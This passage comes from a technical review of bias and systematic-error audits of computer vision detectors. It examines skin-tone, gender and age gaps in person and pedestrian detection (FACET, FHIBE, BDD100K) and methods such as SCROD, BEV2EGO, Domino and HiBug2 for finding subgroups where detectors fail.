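Geometry could explain the larger gap for boxes at 0.75. Suppose a woman's outstretched hand widens her true box from 100 to 130 pixels. A detector that leaves out the hand gets a box IoU of 0.77, just above the 0.75 threshold, although the hand may be only 2% or 3% of her mask. Hair, skirts and raised arms could have the same effect, so part of the box gap may come from poses and clothes that barely affect the mask score.

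The two tests also use different kinds of ground truth. People drew the boxes, but the segmentation model Segment Anything generated the masks, and annotators could only accept or reject them. Both tests probably exclude people whom the model outlined badly. About 11,000 of the 50,000 people remained, most of them fully visible, so neither test includes many hard cases.

### Small groups, overlapping tones and lighting

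Annotators placed the gender presentation of only 95 people in FACET outside the binary. Faster R-CNN's recall for this group at an IoU threshold of 0.75 is 76.8%, or 73 people. Six more accurate boxes would have matched the 83.1% recall for people with more male presentation. The mask test includes even fewer people from this group. Its scores of 92.0% and 74.0% at the two thresholds are consistent with a group of 50, in which each person accounts for two percentage points.

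FACET's tables have no error bars. A rough calculation for the darkest tone, assuming 1,000 independent people, gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 2.5 points at 0.75. Faster R-CNN's gaps are therefore probably not due to chance, but DETR's gap of 0.8 points at 0.5 could be.

The tone labels overlap, so neighbouring tones share many of the same people, and that alone would smooth any trend across tones. Faster R-CNN's average recall falls almost steadily from tone 1 to tone 10, but because of this overlap, the steadiness is weaker evidence than it looks that darker skin makes detection harder.

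FACET's breakdown by hair type, which compares the three lightest skin tones with the three darkest, suggests that something other than skin tone matters. At a threshold of 0.5, recall is higher for the darker group in five of the six hair types. The exception is bald people, for whom recall is 99.0% for lighter tones and 96.7% for darker tones. The darker group's lower overall recall at 0.5 must therefore come from bald people and people whose hair type annotators could not judge. Many of the latter may be wearing hats, facing away or partly hidden.

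Occupation differs by skin tone as well. In FACET, the darkest skin tone applies to 5.3% of farmers but 0.9% of computer users. Someone bending over in a field is probably harder to box than someone sitting at a desk, and the skin tone scores don't adjust for this.

Lighting can produce a skin tone gap even if the detector works equally well on all skin tones, because a person in shadow looks darker to annotators and is harder to detect. Annotators marked 22% of people as dimly lit, so a tester could repeat the comparison on well-lit people only. Gustafson and colleagues did not split their skin tone results this way.

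Annotators also disagree about skin tone. In *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023), 165 people marked a range of possible tones for each image, using either the Monk scale or the older six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The choice of scale did not significantly change how well annotators agreed. They agreed better on portraits than on close-ups of skin without a full face, perhaps because a face gives more context or leads them to guess the person's race. Showing the scale from dark to light instead of light to dark changed how wide a range each annotator marked. Barrett and colleagues also reviewed 50 earlier computer vision papers and found that only nine fully documented their labelling, the uncertainty in it and the resulting mix of tones.

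### FHIBE and informed consent

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators outlined bodies and clothing and marked up to 33 keypoints on each person, such as eyes, elbows and feet.

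Everyone who deliberately appears in a picture signed a consent form designed to meet the European Union's data protection law. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. When someone withdraws, Xiang and colleagues remove the image and replace it with a similar one if they can. The companies that recruited participants could not reward people for referring others, because friends might have felt pressured. An image generator painted over bystanders and details such as licence plates in about 10% of the images.

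Paying people for photographs also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected the sender was not the person shown. They then checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand and found pictures of 14 of them online, so perhaps 3.5% of the people in the dataset never agreed to take part. The removed images were more likely to show older and lighter-skinned people, so removing them changed the mix of groups. Collecting the original 28,703 images cost nearly $308,500, and checking, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more.

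### What FHIBE found about causes

FHIBE covers eight tasks, including person detection, person segmentation and face detection. For these three, Xiang and colleagues use recall averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. To compare groups, they compute

*D* = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group)

If the medians are 0.72 and 0.90, *D* is 0.2. The analysis includes only groups with at least ten people and pairs of groups whose difference is statistically significant. A median can hide complete failures. If a detector scores 0.9 on everyone in one group, and 0.9 on 70% of another group but 0 on the rest, both medians are 0.9 and *D* is 0.

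The largest disparities appeared between groups defined by several attributes at once, such as pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone. This is partly expected, because splitting people more finely produces more and smaller groups, and *D* compares the best and worst groups. Across tasks, the best groups more often included people under 30 and people with lighter skin or Asian ancestry, while the worst more often included people over 50 and people with darker skin or African ancestry.

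Person detection did not follow that pattern. Detectors did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but on people with lighter skin in Xiang and colleagues' tests on FACET. The datasets differ greatly in who appears and where. About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of FACET's.

Xiang and colleagues looked for a cause by training a statistical model to predict a detector's score on each FHIBE image from its annotations, then checking which annotations mattered most. For Faster R-CNN, the number of visible keypoints was a significant factor, because people are harder to detect when more of their body is hidden. Among images with many visible keypoints, they found no significant difference between skin tones. Poses such as lying down and interactions such as hugging also correlated with the scores.

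This fits the hint in FACET's hair results that the skin tone gap occurs among people who are partly hidden, but it doesn't explain why the gap runs in opposite directions in the two datasets. Fully visible people are also easier to detect and fewer in number, so any difference among them is harder to find. If one group really is hidden more often in everyday scenes, the detector still works less well for its members, even though their skin is not the cause.

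The same method produced more specific results for face detection. Both detectors tested did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For one of them, RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair explained much of the difference. The men without visible hair were usually bald, while the women usually wore close-fitting head coverings that left the outline of the face clear. A developer could respond by adding bald people to the training data. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds demographic labels to an older face dataset, notes that earlier studies of face detection disagree about which sex detectors work better on, but agree that they tend to work worse on darker-skinned people.

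### Pedestrian detectors and skin tone

Wilson and colleagues ran an early and influential skin tone audit of detectors on street scenes. They divided pedestrians in BDD100K into Fitzpatrick types 1–3 (lighter) and 4–6 (darker), and tested eight detectors trained on COCO. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, average AP was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. The gap almost vanished at a threshold of 0.5, where the averages were 92.0 and 91.4.

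The gap at 0.75 grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points, when partly hidden people were removed, so occlusion did not explain it. Time of day did not explain it either. A detector trained on BDD100K itself scored lower on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people by day (58.4, against 63.9) but higher at night (53.2, against 41.7), though the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people.

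The whole validation set had just 100 darker-skinned people and 387 lighter-skinned ones. Wilson and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a standard bound for an average over *n* people:

margin = √(ln(*k*/δ) / *n*)

Here *k* is the number of models and δ the accepted chance of error. For one model and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 17 points for the darker group and 9 for the lighter one. The bound is cautious and AP isn't a simple average, so the true uncertainty may be smaller. But all eight detectors ran on the same 100 people, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they would need about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a gap of 5 points.

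Li and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested eight other detectors and counted a person as missed if no predicted box matched them with an IoU above 0.5. The table gives the miss rates in percent. The first four models detect many kinds of object, and the last four are specialised for pedestrians.

| Detector | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
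| YOLOX | 5.2 | 3.8 | 12.6 | 42.5 |
| RetinaNet | 8.3 | 4.4 | 14.4 | 44.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.9 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 26.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.2 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 26.6 |
| ALFNet | 42.6 | 44.0 | 36.6 | 53.5 |
| CSP | 61.4 | 64.8 | 37.7 | 50.4 |
| MGAN | 52.9 | 54.9 | 33.6 | 46.5 |
| PRNet | 59.7 | 59.4 | 44.7 | 61.3 |

On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned and 29.7% of darker-skinned people, and the paper concludes that skin tone makes no significant difference overall. But the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 2.5 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant for three of them. The pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points, though none of their differences was significant.

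The conflict between Li and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues is mostly about the threshold. Li and colleagues used the skin tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had made for BDD100K's training images, and both studies found little overall difference at 0.5. Only Wilson and colleagues tested at 0.75. The gap they found there could come from worse box placement, the small sample or loose boxes around other people counting as false alarms. False alarms don't affect the recall measured in FACET, where there is still a gap at 0.75, although a smaller one.

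Changing the detector can also reverse the skin tone gap on the same photographs. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a newer detector, YOLO11-l, on FACET and found higher recall for people with darker skin. Developers therefore cannot assume that a published skin tone gap will hold if the detector, dataset or threshold changes.

All these tests also leave out people whose skin tone annotators could not judge. Wilson and colleagues labelled only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators contradicted themselves on smaller ones. In FACET, skin tone is unknown for 37% of people. If darkness or distance hides some darker-skinned people from both the annotators and the detector, the comparison omits them. This could be one reason neither BDD100K study found that detectors did worse overall on darker-skinned people at night.

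### Women at night, and children

Li and colleagues found that eight detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day (17.2% and 17.3%). At night, the detectors missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight. The study did not establish the cause, which could involve clothing or distance from the camera.

The age gap is much larger and more consistent. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, with average miss rates of 43.9% and 23.8%. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, had already found the same pattern on a different set of photographs, in all 24 of the leading methods on an older benchmark. Neither FACET nor FHIBE can be used to check this result, because FACET's youngest group is everyone under 25 and FHIBE includes only adults.

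Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller. They show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes, but they don't compare children with adults whose boxes are the same height. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) controls for box height when it compares pedestrians in different poses, and the same method would work for age. Even if size explained the whole gap, children would still be at greater risk. A 1.2-metre child at 20 metres is as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels would leave the car 10 metres less to stop for the child.

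## Generating street scenes to find where detectors fail

An audit of pedestrians by age or skin tone can compare only the groups that someone has thought to label. A detector may also fail on a combination of features that nobody suspected, such as a yellow sports car seen from the side against a grey background. Ordinary test sets contain few examples of any such combination, and often none. To find unknown weak subgroups, researchers either generate pictures of many combinations and check which ones the detector gets wrong, or take its mistakes on existing photographs and group the ones that have something in common.

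### Building a picture around one car

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, took the first approach. SCROD (Segment, Control, Rotate, Outpaint, Detect) tests a detector on pictures of a single car:

1. Segment Anything, a general segmentation model, cuts a car of the chosen type out of a real side-view photograph.
2. A program traces the car's edges, and an image generator redraws the car along them in the chosen colour.
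3. Another model, Zero-1-to-3, predicts how the car would look from the chosen angle.
4. The program shrinks the car and moves it to the chosen position.
5. The background stays a plain colour, or a generator paints a scene around the car from a text prompt.
6. The detector runs on the finished picture.

The researchers make 16 pictures of each combination with different random seeds and look for combinations on which a detector fails nearly every time. They call these "systematic errors". A related paper on image classifiers, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, defines the term more exactly. The members of the subgroup must share something that people can recognise, and the model must have a high excess error on them:

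excess error = model's error on the subgroup − lowest error that any model could achieve on it

Subtracting the second term avoids penalising a model for images that nobody could label. But Metzen and colleagues can't measure that term and assume it is close to zero, so the model is still penalised for missing a car drawn too badly to recognise.

The table shows the percentage of plain-background pictures that five detectors got wrong, for attribute combinations that Boreiko and colleagues selected. Unlisted attributes vary. At 0° the car is side-on, and at −90° it points towards or away from the camera.

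| Combination | YOLOv5n | FCOS | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sports car, −90°, blue background | 98 | 90 | 96 | 94 | 83 |
| Sports car, −50°, grey background, shrunk 6 times | 70 | 50 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Yellow sports car, 0°, grey background, shrunk 2 times | 94 | 31 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Pink smart car, −90°, shrunk 2 times | 100 | 100 | 55 | 19 | 38 |
| Sedan, 0°, blue background, shrunk 6 times | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
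| Average over all combinations | 59 | 30 | 17 | 27 | 7 |

Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator can't be the cause of errors that occur mainly in one detector, because the others recognise the cars in the same images. This is a good argument for the small sedan but not for the black sports car, which all five detectors usually got wrong. Even with the sedan, an artifact left by the generator might confuse only one detector, and that failure would not occur with real cars.

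Faster R-CNN labeled the small sports cars on grey "airplane", and YOLOv5n did the same with the small sedans on blue. A small object on plain blue or grey resembles a photograph of a plane in the sky, so these detectors may be using the background as a shortcut. In the example pictured in the paper, Faster R-CNN's error went away when the researchers enlarged the car and turned the background black at the same time, so the example doesn't show which change mattered.

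On painted backgrounds, FCOS labelled a purple coupe a suitcase in all 16 pictures at −80° and a car in all 16 at −70°. The paper takes such cases as evidence that failures occur only under very specific conditions. But the 16 pictures at each angle show the same drawing of the car in different settings, so the failure may be specific to that drawing rather than common to purple coupes at −80°. Checking this would require several separate drawings at that angle.

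### From one car to a road scene

SCROD draws only one car at a time, so it can't test whether a detector still works when one car partly hides another. Its generator also sometimes places the car in the sea or on top of trees. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) presents a successor, BEV2EGO, which starts from a map of a crossroads seen from above. A program places cars on the map and calculates where each would appear to a camera at street level, how large it would look and which side would be visible. The generator then draws the rest of the picture, with the shape of the road as an extra input to keep the cars on it.

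In this paper, a systematic error is a set of attributes that defines one scene and on which a particular detector does consistently badly. The researchers sampled 1,200 scenes with two cars close together and painted nine versions of each. They score a detector on a scene by its Mean Median Score (MMS), for which lower is better:

MMS = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [1 − median over the nine versions of *c*ᵢ]

Here *c*ᵢ is the highest "car" confidence of any box that overlaps the car with an IoU of at least the *i*-th threshold, and *n* is the number of thresholds. Suppose at a threshold of 0.5 a detector gives the car a confidence of 0.9 in five versions and finds nothing in the other four. The median is 0.9 and the score is 0.1. If it misses the car in one more version, the median drops to 0 and the score rises to 1. The median keeps a few badly painted pictures from determining the score, but it also hides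 a failure that occurs in four of the nine pictures.

The table compares MMS at an IoU threshold of 0.5, in percent, with AP on COCO and with the average error from the earlier paper.

| Detector | AP on COCO | MMS, two cars | MMS, three cars | Average error in SCROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 46.7 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 27 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 23.4 | – |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 7 |
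| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 41.7 | – |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 59 |

YOLOv5x6 has the highest AP on COCO but a much worse MMS than Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-l. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that standard averages are not enough and that detectors need testing on their weakest subgroups. According to the table's caption, the scores come from discovered systematic errors, but according to the text, they are averages over all 1,200 randomly sampled scenes. The reversal therefore applies to typical generated scenes, and the detectors could rank differently on their worst scenes.

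YOLOv5x6's higher MMS may not mean that it misses more cars, because MMS uses raw confidence. A detector that found every car with a confidence of 0.685 would score 31.5 without missing any at the usual thresholds. All five YOLO models tested score between 31.5 and 49.5, while Faster R-CNN and two versions of RT-DETR score between 11.2 and 17.9, which would happen if the YOLO models gave lower confidences. SCROD counted wrong answers, and there YOLOv5x6 did far better than Faster R-CNN. But SCROD's scenes have no overlapping cars, so YOLOv5x6 may also have a real weakness with partly hidden cars. Counting the cars that each detector finds at its normal confidence threshold would show whether YOLOv5x6 misses more of them.

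The finding about car types is better supported. Sports cars had the worst MMS for four of these five detectors in scenes with two cars, and for three of the five in a new set of scenes with three cars.

### Whether the failures recur with real cars

Boreiko and colleagues could not find real photographs that match their generated scenes, so they tested one attribute, how much of a car is hidden. They cut cars out of real photographs, slid one in front of another to make 600 images, and compared how this changed MMS with the change in generated scenes. The rank correlation averaged 0.91 for the main five detectors and 0.66 for all ten models tested. This is reasonable evidence that generated scenes reflect the effect of hiding part of a car. But the 600 images are cut and pasted rather than intact photographs, and the test did not check specific failures, such as the partly hidden sports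 car on a snowy street that YOLOv5x6 labelled a boat.

Metzen and colleagues checked one specific failure on real photographs, though for classifiers rather than detectors. They found that some models mistake a small orange minivan for a snowplough when it is shown from behind in front of a snowy forest. They suggest that this happens because snowploughs are more often orange and more often in snow, and because the view from behind doesn't show that the minivan has no blade. VGG16 made the mistake on 25% of the generated pictures and ConvNeXt-B on 1%. They then found 16 real photographs that fit the description, of which VGG16 got 8 wrong and ConvNeXt-B got 6 wrong.

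The failure therefore occurs in real photographs, and more often than in generated ones. But the large difference between the two models almost disappeared there. There were only sixteen photographs, and the paper gives no error rate on ordinary real minivans for comparison. Still, the results suggest that generated pictures are better for finding a possible weakness than for deciding which model has it.

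### Grouping mistakes in existing photographs

The second approach, slice discovery, avoids the question of realism because it starts with real images that a model got wrong. A "slice" is a subgroup whose members have something in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known methods. The method first uses CLIP or a similar model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It then looks for clusters of images with similar content, true labels and model predictions. Finally, it picks the phrase whose list of numbers best fits each cluster.

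The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 problems where they knew the weak slice. It found the slice in 36% of them, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security, since a model may fail on slices the tool doesn't find.

Domino needs one label and one prediction per image. In detection, a photograph may show eight pedestrians, of whom the detector finds seven. If the program marks the whole photograph as an error, the cluster will mostly reflect the seven the detector found. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this reduces accuracy for one weakness, faces partly hidden by objects. When its method judged each face separately, 80% of its ten best matches were correct, compared with 60% when it judged whole images.

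Methods that compare labels with predictions also have trouble treating each object separately, because a missed object has no predicted box and a false alarm has no true one. *VISLIX* (2025) describes each error by the contents of its box and of a larger region around it, then clusters the misses and false alarms together. A cluster that contains only errors always has an error rate of 100%, so it can't show that the detector is unusually bad at handling similar cases. *VISLIX* therefore adds correct detections close to each cluster before computing precision and recall.

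Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, use the detector's loss instead of its predictions. Their method gives each image *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

maximise over *w*: Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

with a limit on the total weight. Here *l*ᵢ is the loss on image *i*, and *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is one of the most similar images to *i* and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours images on which the detector does badly, and the second favours images that resemble each other.

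On real driving photographs from BDD100K, the method picked out a slice of night scenes without any label for time of day. In this slice, a YOLOv7 detector had an AP of 53.8 on pedestrians, compared with 71.4 overall, and 57.3 on traffic lights, compared with 69.2 overall. Most people would expect night scenes to be hard, so this result is useful mainly as a check that the search works.

### Whether people can use the slices

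Someone still has to look at a slice and say what is wrong with it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students. Each saw 12 groups of COCO photographs and described where they thought the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's mistakes. The researchers then looked for more photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

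Of the testable descriptions, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Three people saw each slice, and all three agreed on what it showed for just a quarter of the slices from the two methods.

A slice that looked convincing was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the methods choose images where the model makes errors. A slice might show 20 giraffes behind trees, nearly all of which the model missed, even though it finds most other giraffes behind trees.

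The study provides limited evidence about detection because its model, which the paper calls an object detector, only lists the objects in a photograph and draws no boxes. The students therefore never had to explain a misplaced box. The researchers also dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, so the test left out descriptions of the rare subgroups that people are least likely to think of in advance.

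### How many subgroups fail by chance

A search over enough combinations of attributes will always find some on which a detector does badly. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used GPT to label photographs from the driving dataset KITTI with attributes such as visibility and background clutter. It then kept the combinations of three attributes that had at least 10 items and an average IoU at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. This gave between 2,014 and 4,808 "error slices" for each of four detectors.

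Some of these could be noise. Suppose a detector finds 80% of objects, always with an IoU of 0.9, and misses the others at random. Its average IoU is 0.72. A group of ten objects falls at least 0.2 below that if the detector misses five or more of them, which happens by chance in 3.3% of such groups. Searching 10,000 groups of ten would therefore yield about 330 error slices even though no attribute affects detection. A group of 50 falls that far below the average by chance only about once in 10,000 groups.

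Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors, which they attribute to difficulties inherent in the task. But all the detectors ran on the same photographs. A few very hard objects can lower the scores of dozens of overlapping slices for every detector, so the agreement doesn't show that the attributes cause the low scores.

Retraining provides a better check of whether the slices are useful. Adding 500 training images that matched one detector's worst slices raised its AP on separate test images from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with only 0.655 after adding 500 random images. At least some of the slices therefore reflect real weaknesses, though images chosen only for being difficult might also have helped.

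Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of tests by starting from specific hypotheses. A language model proposes them, for example "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits. They keep a hypothesis if errors become more common as the fit improves. Their main test takes the steepest such rise in any stretch of at least five objects, which gives chance many opportunities. They also tried rank correlation with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and keeps all those up to the last rank *k* at which

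*p*ₖ ≤ *k* · *q* / *m*

where *q* is the share of false findings that the tester will accept on average. With 102 hypotheses and *q* = 0.05, a hypothesis that is the only one to pass needs a p-value of about 0.0005 or less, and the limit is looser when several pass together. Without a correction, about five of 102 useless hypotheses would pass at the 5% level, and about 183 of 3,666, the number of attribute combinations that *HiBug2* produced on the same data. The results changed little with the correction.

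To build the data for this comparison, three researchers studied the mistakes of several models on about 12,000 real photographs and wrote down 42 kinds of failure, 21 each for detection and segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours finding the objects that fit. For every other object, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer. This removed random mistakes that could mislead a search, so chance findings were less likely than they would normally be. On the detection failures, 73% of their method's ten best matches for each kind were correct, compared with 63% for *HiBug2*. Both methods did worse on false alarms than on missed objects.

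### Who chooses the attributes

A generator can test only the attributes someone gives it. For the minivans, Metzen and colleagues chose five attributes with 18,720 combinations and tested 1,230 of them, selected so that every possible combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. This works when a failure depends on three attributes or fewer. BEV2EGO's settings for angle, size, resolution, type, colour and background allow more than 200,000 combinations for one car, not counting its position or the second car. Its 1,200 random scenes can reveal broad patterns, such as trouble with sports cars, but will miss most failures as narrow as the purple coupe at −80°.

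Sampling all values equally also gives a purple coupe by a lake the same weight as a grey sedan in a city. This is sensible for finding rare failures, but it means the average error over generated scenes doesn't estimate how often a detector will fail on the road.

Language models replace the human choice with common knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 62% on the measure above when it used only hypotheses that the language model proposed from a description of the task, and 21% when it used only hypotheses drawn from the photographs. Most of the difficulties it found were therefore ones that an informed person might have listed without seeing the data. *HiBug2* also gets its attributes from a language model, but the model compares pairs of photographs to find differences, which can reveal features peculiar to the dataset.

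*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues for fixing the attributes in advance. It applies this approach to a segmentation model on Cityscapes, among others, and argues that the resulting slices are easier to act on than Domino's, whose descriptions were less useful. One of Domino's slices in the comparison had a slightly lower error than the data as a whole. However, a fixed list can leave out something important. BEV2EGO, for example, has six backgrounds (a forest, a beach, a city, a snowy street, a highway and a lake), and its list of attributes has no setting for night, the weakness that Yu and colleagues' search found in real photographs.
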